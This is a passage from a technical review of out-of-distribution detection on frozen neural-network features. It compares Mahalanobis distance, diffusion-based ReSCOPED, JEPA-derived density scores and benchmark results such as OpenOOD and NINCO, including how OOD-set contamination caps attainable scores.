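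The 22 networks also provide fewer than 22 independent observations, because 6 are versions of EVA02 and another 5 are ViTs from one training recipe. Janiak and colleagues consider 32 candidate properties of these networks: ten summaries of the spectrum for each of three covariance matrices, and two measures of intrinsic dimension. Among 32 unrelated random quantities measured on 22 independent networks, the strongest correlation with FPR@95 would typically be about 0.5 by chance. Combining properties in pairs gives hundreds more candidates. A convincing check would fix the formula using some families of networks and then predict the ranking within others. To show causation, researchers would have to train networks that differ in only one respect.

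### Neural collapse

Research on neural collapse comes closer to such experiments. When a classifier keeps training after it has fitted its training set, the features of each class shrink towards a single point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) describes the idealized form, in which the covariance within classes goes to zero and the class means end up equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three classes. MahaVar assumes the same arrangement.

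Collapse could help or hurt detection with Mahalanobis distance. If the spread of ID features around their class means shrinks to a tenth of its original size and an OOD image's features stay where they were, the image's distance in standard deviations rises tenfold. However, a network that maps every dog to nearly the same point might also map a wolf there, and then no score computed from those features could detect the wolf.

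The evidence is mixed. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares layers of a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed layers had lower detection error but transferred worse to other classification tasks. In a small ViT, the average detection error over eight OOD sets was 83.2% for a more collapsed layer and 90.9% for a less collapsed one. About half the gap comes from CIFAR-100 alone, and layers of a network also differ in ways other than collapse. *NECO* (2023), which builds a detector on neural collapse, also cites earlier work in which collapsed networks detected OOD data better.

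Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite from an experiment that changes the training. Ray trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual classification loss and another with the same loss plus CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each feature vector towards its class mean. CenterLoss raised classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray attributes the drop to overly tight clusters, which shrink the margins between classes and distort the covariance.

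The difference is small, and the detector is more complex than a simple score. Ray joins features from two layers, scales them to length 1 and computes a Mahalanobis distance. A small network then combines this distance with a cosine similarity and the classifier's uncertainty. The network trains partly on 5,000 real SVHN images, and SVHN is also one of the three OOD test sets. The other two are random noise and 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The experiment therefore does not show how CenterLoss affects Mahalanobis distance alone.

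Papers also give conflicting accounts of earlier work. Ray cites a study by Haas and colleagues as showing that unit-length normalization brings on neural collapse early and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues as showing that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that normalization partly repairs this.

Both effects may be real, because measures of collapse use only ID data. They capture how tightly images of dogs cluster, for example, but not where an image of a wolf falls relative to them. That position probably depends on which classes the network was trained to separate. A network that has to separate many similar animals needs features that distinguish them, while one trained on a few very different classes can discard most of the information in an image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes an especially severe loss of feature dimensions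 in classifiers trained on images from a single domain.

### Extractors trained to produce Gaussian features

Some extractors are trained to produce a very different geometry. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns without labels by making the embedding of one view of an image, such as a crop, predictable from the embedding of another view. A model could solve this task by giving every image the same embedding, so training has to prevent this. In *LeJEPA* (2025), Balestriero and LeCun push the distribution of embeddings across images towards a standard Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction. They argue that this is the safest shape when the later task is unknown. Their regularizer, SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and tests whether the projections onto each direction follow a standard Gaussian.

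If this training succeeded completely, a single Gaussian would be the correct density model by design, and a normalizing flow could not improve on it. With mean zero and an identity covariance, the label-free Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of the embedding. The detector could then separate inputs only by length, because every direction is equally common among ID images. *SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Dunitz et al., 2026) goes further and trains for embeddings spread evenly over a sphere, since a Gaussian's uneven density skews the neighbourhoods that nearest-neighbour methods use. On such a sphere the ID density is the same everywhere an input can land, so even a perfect density model would rank all inputs equally. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) instead trains with Gaussian mixtures, because it argues that one Gaussian is often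 too restrictive.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that real LeJEPA embeddings are not Gaussian. SIGReg is a weak test at ordinary batch sizes. With 64 dimensions and 256 images per batch, the batches they constructed to be confined to 48 dimensions always passed SIGReg, and 90% of those confined to 32 passed. Larger batches improved detection, but more random directions did not.

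The rest of the training objective also pushes the embeddings away from a Gaussian distribution. If all views of image $i$ have an embedding of length $\rho_i$ and their directions disagree by $D_i$, the prediction term is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$. For a given set of lengths, this sum is smallest when the more ambiguous images, whose views disagree more, have the shorter embeddings. For example, with lengths of 15 and 17 and disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, the sum is 119 if the more ambiguous image gets the shorter embedding and 138 if it gets the longer one. In a true Gaussian, length would be independent of direction, but here it depends on how ambiguous the image is.

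Das and Chaudhari therefore train with a different regularizer, PolarReg, which matches the overall distributions of embedding lengths and angles to those of a Gaussian but lets the two depend on each other. Images unlike the training data should then have unusually short embeddings. In 256 dimensions, the lengths of Gaussian vectors average about 16 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a threshold of about 14.8 should flag 5% of ID images and can be set without ID data. On a ViT-B trained this way on ImageNet, embedding length gave an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.95 for galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. The AUROC reached 0.99 for images averaged over 8 × 8 blocks but was near chance for mild blur, which the network learns to ignore during training.

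These results are evidence against using Gaussian density as a score. PolarReg keeps the variance close to 1 in every direction, so the label-free Mahalanobis distance is nearly the squared length of the embedding and would rank the shortest embeddings as the most normal. Its AUROC would be roughly 0.05 to 0.20 on the galaxies, X-rays and retina scans. Typicality tests are designed for this case. The length test's results look modest for such far-OOD data, and Das and Chaudhari do not compare it with kNN or class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. The Gaussian target also applies only to the output of a small projection network, while classifiers and most detectors use that network's input.

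### Reading a density from the Jacobian

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, look for the density in how the network got its embeddings into this shape. To spread unevenly distributed images evenly over the embedding space, a network has to stretch the regions where images are dense. For example, if $x$ has density $2x$ on [0, 1], the map $f(x)=x^2$ makes it uniform, and the slope of $f$ is $2x$, exactly the original density. In many dimensions the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the Jacobian measure the stretching, and the proposed density readout is

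$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x)=\sum_k\log\sigma_k\big(J_f(x)\big).$$

This resembles the volume term of a normalizing flow, and higher values indicate more probable inputs. The network does not have to be invertible, but when several inputs share an embedding, the theory determines only their combined density, not the density of each. The result also assumes that training has fully reached its objective.

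On synthetic Gaussian mixtures, the score's correlation with the true log density was between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the dimension and the number of samples. For real images, Balestriero and colleagues applied it to I-JEPA, DINOv2 and MetaCLIP and plotted the scores of 5,000 images from each of several datasets. Galaxies and handwritten digits scored lower than ImageNet photographs. The paper shows this in histograms but gives no AUROC, and both are far-OOD datasets that simple scores usually detect well. Within bird classes, flying birds scored high and seated birds low. Flying birds often have plain sky behind them, so the score may have the same bias toward simple backgrounds that made pixel likelihoods unreliable.

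JEPA-SCORE estimates density under the pretraining data, which may differ greatly from the ID data. *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) used DINOv2 to find the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest JEPA-SCORE. Birds made up 60% of them and airplanes 24%, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. Ostriches and stealth aircraft are rare among web images, but they belong to CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector that flagged them would raise false alarms. Selecting images by average distance to their nearest neighbours within CIFAR-10 gave a much wider range of classes.

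The score also takes a lot of computation. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and 768 features, the Jacobian has about 116 million entries, and the exact score needs all its singular values. Park and Um approximate it with about ten of the largest, which was enough to steer an image generator towards rare images. *LeCellModel* (2026) uses the score as a stand-in for density in gene-expression data from single cells. *LevyScore* needs less computation. It measures how far an embedding departs from the Gaussian that pretraining should have produced, so it again matters whether pretraining did produce one.

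## Scaling experiments that vary the extractor and the detector together

Public checkpoints differ in too many ways to show how better features affect the choice of detector. A more direct experiment uses one family of networks in several sizes and fits both a simple score and a richer density model to each network's features. Barkley and colleagues published the most complete experiment of this kind in May 2026. It covers 59 combinations of a backbone and a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text. All the backbones are frozen, and neither detector uses class labels.

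Barkley and colleagues compare a simple score, the label-free Mahalanobis distance, with ReSCOPED. The Mahalanobis distance uses one Gaussian fitted to all the ID features, while ReSCOPED trains a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters on the same features. They conclude that both detectors improve as the backbone does, and that the gap between them becomes negligible.

### The ratio behind ReSCOPED

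ReSCOPED does not compute a likelihood, so it avoids following the diffusion path from features to noise. Instead it uses two local properties of the log density. One is its gradient, $g(z)=\nabla\log p(z)$, which diffusion models learn directly. (The diffusion literature calls this gradient the score, which has nothing to do with a detector's score.) The other is the curvature, $\kappa(z)=-\operatorname{tr}\nabla g(z)$, which is large where the log density bends downwards steeply. The statistic is

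$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}.$$

For data drawn from $p$, the numerator and the denominator have the same average. In one dimension,

$$(\log p)''=\frac{p''}{p}-\left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^2,$$

and averaging over $p$ turns the first term into $\int p''$. This integral is zero because the slope of the density vanishes at both ends. The average curvature therefore equals the average squared gradient, and the same argument works in many dimensions.

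A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions makes a good check. Its log density is $-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$ plus a constant, so the gradient is $-z$ and the curvature is $d$. This gives

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{d}.$$

With 768 features, $T$ averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Multiplying a typical input by 1.2 raises $T$ to 1.44, and halving it lowers $T$ to 0.25, both far outside the normal range. $T$ works like a typicality test, whereas Mahalanobis distance would rank the halved input as unusually normal.

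Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) introduced this ratio in *SCOPED* for diffusion models trained on pixels. They found that its normal value varies between datasets, models and noise levels, so a fixed threshold near 1 would be unreliable. Their detector therefore fits a kernel density estimate to the values of $T$ on ID data and flags inputs whose $T$ is rare, whether high or low. A density estimate that fails in hundreds of dimensions can work well here because $T$ is a single number. ReSCOPED keeps this step but uses features instead of pixels.

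The Gaussian case also shows how ReSCOPED differs from Mahalanobis distance when the variances are unequal. If the mean is zero and $a_i$ is the input's coordinate along a direction with variance $\lambda_i$, then

$$T(z)=\frac{\sum_i a_i^2/\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\lambda_i}.$$

Mahalanobis distance divides each squared coordinate by its variance, but $T$ divides by the variance squared. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.25, the squared Mahalanobis distances of (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) are 2.25 and 9, a ratio of 4. Their values of $T$ are 0.13 and 8.47, a ratio of 64. The diffusion model reduces this effect somewhat because it learns the density of features with a little noise added. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\sigma^2$ to every variance, which limits the weight of low-variance coordinates.

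ReSCOPED can beat Mahalanobis distance even on perfectly Gaussian features, just by weighting directions differently or by flagging inputs too close to the mean. One could compute the same ratio from the fitted Gaussian without training a network. Barkley and colleagues do not include this control, so it is hard to attribute ReSCOPED's wins to a richer density model.

### Near-OOD images on ImageNet-200

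The hardest image test uses ImageNet-200 as ID data and the near-OOD sets SSB-hard and NINCO. The backbones are three sizes of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. AUROCs were as follows:

| DINOv3 size | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED | Average, Mahalanobis | Average, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
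| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

Moving from the small backbone to the large one raises the average by 0.180 for Mahalanobis distance and by 0.268 for ReSCOPED. Choosing the better detector adds at most 0.093 on any one backbone. Anyone who can run a larger extractor will therefore gain more from it than from changing the detector.

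Mahalanobis distance leads by 0.093 on the small backbone, trails by 0.037 on the base one and leads by 0.005 on the large one. The gap shrinks, but the results don't show a simple method gradually catching up with a better one. If anything, the diffusion detector was the one that had to catch up, since its AUROC on the small backbone was not far above chance.

The comparison also covers only three backbones, so the gaps would come out in decreasing order one time in six even if they were unrelated to backbone size. The paper reports a single result for each combination, so it is unclear how much the 0.037 lead on the base model would change if the diffusion model were retrained.

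### CIFAR images, faces and house numbers

For smaller images, Barkley and colleagues used CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA in turn as ID data and tested each against the other two and CIFAR-100. They shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels and then enlarged it to the backbone's input size, so that neither detector could exploit differences in resolution. The table shows the two hardest pairs, both with CIFAR-10 as ID data, and the average over all nine pairs. Each cell lists the result for Mahalanobis distance first and ReSCOPED second.

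| Extractor | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Average of nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, base | 0.942 / 0.885 | 0.869 / 0.759 | 0.978 / 0.958 |
| DINO, base | 0.761 / 0.683 | 0.895 / 0.819 | 0.961 / 0.942 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.829 / 0.698 | 0.952 / 0.894 | 0.975 / 0.953 |
| DINOv3, small | 0.997 / 0.994 | 0.864 / 0.864 | 0.984 / 0.983 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.990 / 0.968 | 0.923 / 0.919 | 0.990 / 0.986 |
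| DINOv3, large | 0.983 / 0.969 | 0.970 / 0.969 | 0.994 / 0.992 |

(The paper lists an average of 0.989 for Mahalanobis distance on the supervised ViT, but its nine results average 0.978.)

A larger DINOv3 is much better at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 but slightly worse at separating it from the house numbers in SVHN. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC rises from 0.864 to 0.970 on CIFAR-100 but falls from 0.997 to 0.983 on SVHN, where the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 0.3% to 1.7%. A backbone can therefore improve on the near-OOD task and get worse on the far-OOD one, and averaging the two scores would hide the decline.

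These results are weak evidence about whether the detectors converge as DINOv3 grows, because the detectors already performed almost equally well with the small backbone. On CIFAR-100 they were tied with that backbone and within 0.004 of each other with the other two. On SVHN the gap went from 0.003 to 0.022 to 0.014, so it grew overall. Even the 0.014 gap may matter, since ReSCOPED misorders 3.1% of pairs and Mahalanobis distance misorders 1.7%.

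The comparison across DINO generations supports convergence better. At the same base size, the average gap is 0.019 for DINO, 0.022 for DINOv2 and 0.004 for DINOv3, and nearly all of the gap comes from the two pairs in the table. The change seems to come more from DINOv3's training than from size alone. On CIFAR-100, the better backbone still depends on the detector. Mahalanobis distance works better with DINOv2 (0.952 against 0.923), while ReSCOPED works better with DINOv3 (0.919 against 0.894).

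Moving from pixels to features made a far larger difference. SCOPED, the pixel version of the diffusion detector, scored an AUROC of 0.477 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly worse than guessing. ReSCOPED, using features from the large DINOv3, scored 0.969 on the same task. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it scored 0.943, close to the 0.962 of the best network that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned with labels.

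### Text and the cost of a check

For text, the backbones are BERT, an older language model, and three sizes of Qwen3, a modern one. Barkley and colleagues average each model's internal vectors over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text and fit both detectors to the result. CLINC150 consists of requests to a digital assistant, with requests outside its supported range as OOD data. SST consists of film reviews, and the OOD texts come from other collections. These are the AUROCs:

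| Extractor | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On SST, the gap between the diffusion detector and Mahalanobis distance shrinks from 0.175 to 0.002 as Qwen3 gets larger. This is the clearest case of convergence in the paper, and almost all of it comes from the diffusion detector improving. Mahalanobis distance was already good on the smallest Qwen3 and even better on BERT. On CLINC150, the two detectors are within 0.006 of each other at every Qwen3 size, so scale mainly improves both.

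A better language model does not always make a better extractor for OOD detection. A frozen Qwen3-4B with one Gaussian easily beats the best fine-tuned version of BERT in the comparison on CLINC150, where BERT reached 0.821, but does worse on SST, where BERT reached 0.981.

Barkley and colleagues suggest using such a detector to screen prompts before a language model starts generating its answer. The model first processes the whole prompt, and the detector can use the vectors from that stage to reject the prompt or send it to another system. ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds for Qwen3-4B on an Nvidia RTX 4090, since it needs one pass through the small diffusion model and one derivative calculation. Training ReSCOPED takes two minutes on one graphics card.

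Computation is hardly a reason to reject the diffusion detector, since it needs so little. But Mahalanobis distance needs only about 6.6 million multiplications for the same 2,560 features, and it requires no training or noise level. If the AUROCs are 0.903 and 0.900, ReSCOPED's added complexity has no practical benefit on this task.

The paper also shows ReSCOPED scoring prompts as each token is added. In the two examples shown, the ID request's score drops below the threshold as more words arrive, while the OOD request's score stays above it for most of the request. Early scores are unstable because they average only a few tokens, while the detector was trained on complete requests.

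### How strong the case for convergence is

The paper's tables allow 68 comparisons between the two detectors, a few more than the 59 pairings it counts. Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC in 41, the two tie in 22, and ReSCOPED leads in 5. Three of those five are on ImageNet-200, one is BERT on CLINC150, and one is a lead of 0.001 on a nearly solved task. Many of the comparisons are uninformative because both detectors score close to 1. Still, the simple Mahalanobis score rarely loses at any scale in these experiments, which is a stronger result than the paper's summary that the lead changes between the detectors on weaker backbones.

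Barkley and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they compare only two detectors and that others might not converge in the same way. They did not test a normalizing flow, a mixture or an ordinary diffusion likelihood. They also chose the noise level for ReSCOPED from a trial on SVHN against CelebA, which uses real OOD data and is one of the nine test pairs. That probably matters little, because AUROC stayed near its best over a broad range of noise levels in both images and text.

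The missing kNN score is a more serious gap. Bhuyan's experiments with kNN on DINOv2 features gave AUROCs of 0.978 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.976 against CIFAR-100. Both detectors in the DINOv2 row above score far below the first figure and below the second. The comparison is loose because the two papers may have prepared the images differently or used different sizes of DINOv2. But it suggests that on some backbones the choice between two simple scores matters more than the choice between a Gaussian and a diffusion model. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* did apply kNN to DINOv2, but only at base size, so its results don't show how kNN's performance changes with model size.

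Two detectors with the same AUROC can miss different images. Suppose half the OOD images have unusual shapes and the other half have unusual textures. One detector might separate the first half from in-distribution images perfectly and perform at chance on the second, while another does the reverse. Both would have an AUROC of 0.75, but combining them could work much better. Evidence that ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis distance miss the same images would make the case for convergence much stronger.

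Two detectors can agree exactly and both be poor, like the Gaussian and the perfect flow in the earlier example with a thousand features. To find out how much better detection could be, one needs an estimate of the best performance the features allow. *MOOD* (2026) runs 15 detectors, including kNN, Mahalanobis distance, a kernel density estimate and a RealNVP flow, on frozen features from networks that predict properties of materials. It also trains two classifiers on examples labelled ID or OOD, which nobody could do in real use, to estimate how much of the difference between ID and OOD the features contain. The same design would suit the DINOv3 and Qwen3 families well.

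### A ceiling that simple scores do not reach

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) measures a ceiling of this kind for twelve image networks, the largest being the giant version of DINOv2. The ceiling is the performance of an oracle classifier trained on both ID and OOD features. The study compares it with the best of six existing scores, which include plain and relative Mahalanobis distance, maximum softmax probability and energy.

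When ImageNet is the ID data and the OOD data is ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set of other classes from ImageNet-21k, the best existing score performs worse than the oracle at every scale. The oracle improves slowly with scale, and its error is still over 5% on the largest network because some ID and OOD images have indistinguishable features. No detector using those features could remove this error.

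The gap between the best existing score and the oracle comes largely from features that are irrelevant to the particular OOD set. To measure this, the study found the directions of largest variance in the ID and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This closed much of the gap while still using a single simple score. But choosing these directions requires OOD data, and directions that work well for one OOD set can work poorly for another.

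So simple scores leave much useful information unused, even on very strong features. A richer density model might not use it either, because it also learns from ID data alone. In the same study, moving the covariance of a class-conditional Gaussian model towards the identity matrix made the model fit a ResNet-50's features worse but detect OOD images steadily better.

### Other experiments across model sizes

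In an earlier experiment, the scores did not converge as the extractor grew. *Plex* (2022) applied plain and relative Mahalanobis distance to pretrained vision transformers that had not been fine-tuned on the ID data. It used models of three sizes pretrained on JFT, which is about ten times the size of ImageNet-21k, and a second large model pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Each cell gives the AUROC for plain and then relative distance, and each column heading lists the ID dataset first.

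| Network | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, JFT | 0.596 / 0.843 | 0.449 / 0.814 | 0.670 / 0.805 | 0.592 / 0.678 |
| Base, JFT | 0.797 / 0.938 | 0.643 / 0.848 | 0.733 / 0.863 | 0.679 / 0.769 |
| Large, JFT | 0.717 / 0.967 | 0.586 / 0.875 | 0.716 / 0.890 | 0.690 / 0.821 |
| Large, ImageNet-21k | 0.895 / 0.957 | 0.956 / 0.932 | 0.864 / 0.919 | 0.902 / 0.915 |

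The average advantage of relative distance is 0.21 on the small network, 0.14 on the base network and 0.21 on the large one. Switching the large network's pretraining data to ImageNet-21k reduces the advantage to 0.03. ImageNet-21k, the smaller dataset, may be closer to the CIFAR images, and its classes probably overlap with some of the OOD classes. The choice of score still mattered when only the network's size increased, and plain Mahalanobis distance got worse on three of the four pairs when the network grew from base to large.

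Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested frozen LLaMA language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* On near-OOD requests, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance were within 0.02 of each other at every size, with no sign that the gap shrank as the models grew. Scores computed from the model's outputs still performed worse than the distance scores at the largest size. On banking requests, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.951 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.823 with maximum softmax probability.

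The clearest contrary result comes from medical images. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) trains a small autoencoder, a network that compresses a feature vector and reconstructs it, and computes a Mahalanobis distance on the reconstruction errors. The paper compares this method with Mahalanobis++, a simpler score, on small and base versions of a supervised ViT and DINOv3, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Mahalanobis++ generally did notably worse on the larger backbones, while the autoencoder method maintained its performance.

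Di Salvo and colleagues blame the difficulty of estimating a large covariance, which is plausible for the skin images because there are only 1,535 training images and the feature vector grows from 384 to 768 numbers. If the true variance were the same in every direction, a standard result on random matrices implies that the estimated variances would range from about 0.25 to 2.25 times the true value with 384 features, and from about 0.09 to 2.9 times with 768. Dividing by the smallest estimates adds a lot of noise to the distances. However, the autoencoder method inverts a covariance of the same size, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. The ID sets in the DINOv3 experiments are much larger, so their results may not carry over to a hospital with a thousand images.

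Larger backbones do not always help in anomaly detection on image patches, where the task is to find a defect or lesion within an image. *SubspaceAD* (2026) fits a single linear subspace to patch features from industrial photographs and gets no improvement from replacing the giant DINOv2 with the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a richer density model, which predicts each patch's features from those of earlier patches. On brain scans, its AUROC was 0.984 with both the small and the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3.

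Even with a strong backbone, one simple model is not always sufficient. In *One Subspace Is Not Enough*, Pröll and Hegenbart (2026) replace the single subspace with up to 128 local ones, each fitted to a cluster of similar patches. With one, two or four training images, this raises the image-level AUROC by 0.012 to 0.018 on the giant DINOv2, and it also helps on the large DINOv3. A single subspace needs about 940 directions to cover 99% of the variation across a whole object, while a typical local one needs about 312. The model can miss a defect that lies along directions it accepts as normal variation, and each local subspace accepts fewer of these directions. Fitting the local subspaces takes only clustering and linear algebra, with no network to train.

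## Large benchmark surveys

Benchmark surveys run dozens of detectors on the same networks and images, which makes it harder to pick conditions that suit one method. However, they rarely include richer density models. Zhang and colleagues leave flows and other generative models out of OpenOOD v1.5 because these often need specialized training, have not yet worked on data of ImageNet's size, and usually do worse. The surveys therefore mostly compare simple feature scores with scores computed from a classifier's outputs.

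### OpenOOD and its second version

The first version of *OpenOOD* put 35 methods into one codebase and tested them on nine benchmarks. It removed images that belonged to the ID classes, such as 1,207 Tiny ImageNet pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Among the detectors that need no extra training, kNN had the best near-OOD average. Plain Mahalanobis distance had near-OOD AUROCs of only 0.665 for CIFAR-10 and 0.514 for CIFAR-100. Each method ran only once, so small differences meant little.

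For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller networks three times and set aside OOD images for tuning. They found that no method performed best in every test. ASH, one of the newer methods, removes most of a network's feature values and rescales the rest before computing the energy score. Each cell below gives the AUROC, first on near-OOD data and then on far-OOD data.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
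|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| kNN | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 / 0.904 | 0.774 / 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.957 |

ASH is the best of these six on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, kNN does better than maximum softmax probability on far-OOD data but worse on near-OOD data, which an overall average would not show. The ranking also changes with the network. ASH and ReAct get much worse on a ViT and a Swin Transformer, while relative Mahalanobis distance works much better on transformers than on ResNets.

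On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, kNN outperformed maximum softmax probability at near-OOD detection in the first version of the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.808 against 0.693, but did worse in version 1.5, with 0.711 against 0.760. The most obvious change between the versions is in the OOD sets. The first version included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near-OOD group, while version 1.5 moved both to the far-OOD group and replaced them with SSB-hard and NINCO.

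The result for Mahalanobis distance changed even more on CIFAR-10, from 0.665 to 0.842, with the same near-OOD sources and type of network. Random variation cannot explain the change, since the three runs in version 1.5 had a standard deviation of 0.024. Version 1.5 lists a multi-layer form of the score separately, at 0.604, so the first version may have used something closer to that form.

Tuning on OOD images gives some detectors an advantage they would not have in practice. For ImageNet, the tuning images in OpenOOD version 1.5 come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test sets. ASH and ReAct have settings to tune on these images, while basic Mahalanobis distance has none.

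Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2 with a linear classifier. It beat a supervised ViT of the same size on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, with only maximum softmax probability and the largest logit as detectors. Better features can help even the simplest scores. In another test, they counted corrupted and restyled ImageNet images as ID because their labels had not changed. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors then fell by more than 0.10. Many detectors apparently respond to changes in style as well as to new classes.

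### Known objects in the OOD sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. Many showed objects from the thousand ImageNet classes. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". In other cases an image happens to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as an airplane in a photograph labelled "sky".

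This contamination limits the score that even a perfect detector can get. Suppose a share $c$ of the OOD set shows ID objects, and the detector scores these images like any other ID image. It ranks the genuine OOD images correctly every time and the rest correctly half the time, so

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-c)\cdot 1+c\cdot\tfrac12=1-\tfrac c2 .$$

It also accepts 95% of the contaminated images at the usual threshold, so its FPR@95 is $0.95c$. These formulas give the following limits for the measured shares.

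| OOD set | Images with ID objects | Highest AUROC | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 | 2% |

SSB-hard supplies half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average on ImageNet, so part of the average's difficulty comes from images that a good detector should accept. Some published results exceed these limits, including the AUROC of 0.982 that Cook and colleagues' flow had on Textures. A detector can score that high only if it also flags many pictures of ImageNet objects, presumably because close-ups of patterns look unlike ordinary photographs. Such a result reflects sensitivity to style more than recognition of new classes.

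Contamination also penalizes better networks. In one example, a ViT recognizes the pole beside an empty desert road and accepts the image with high confidence. The benchmark counts this as an error, but it counts a weaker ResNet-50 as correct when it misses the pole and rejects the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the FPR@95 of a ViT fell by 25.6 points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. The contamination had made Mahalanobis distance, the simple feature score, look weaker relative to the softmax baseline.

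NINCO, a replacement for older test sets, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, all inspected by its creators. Some detectors rank differently on it. With one pretrained ViT, the best detector on the older sets was ViM, which combines the Residual score with the classifier's logits. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance came first, and relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth to second.

However, no feature score wins on every network. Relative Mahalanobis distance has a lower average FPR@95 than maximum softmax probability on 22 of the 26 classifiers in the NINCO results, plain Mahalanobis distance on 15 and kNN on only 10. Plain Mahalanobis distance has the best result, 27.5% on a ViT, and one of the worst, 87.4% on an EfficientNet with slightly higher ImageNet accuracy. These results predate Müller and Hein's unit-length scaling.

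The ViT with Mahalanobis distance has the best average, but it still accepts as in-distribution 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which it tends to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confuses with bagels. The fur seals can be recognized, since a ViT that classifies all the ImageNet-21k classes labels 92% of them correctly.

The most recent benchmark of this kind, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. On every network tested, a score from the Mahalanobis family is the best of 21 detectors or within 2.3 points of the best. Detectors that reshape a network's activations or weights are the weakest group, although one of them, ASH, led on the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD. No detector does well in absolute terms, as the lowest FPR@95 for any combination of network and detector is 64.4%. A large EVA02 network averages 21.2% on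 other OOD sets and 65.0% on this one.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also reports that removing contaminated images from eleven older OOD sets lowered average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so contamination accounted for nearly half of the apparent error rate.

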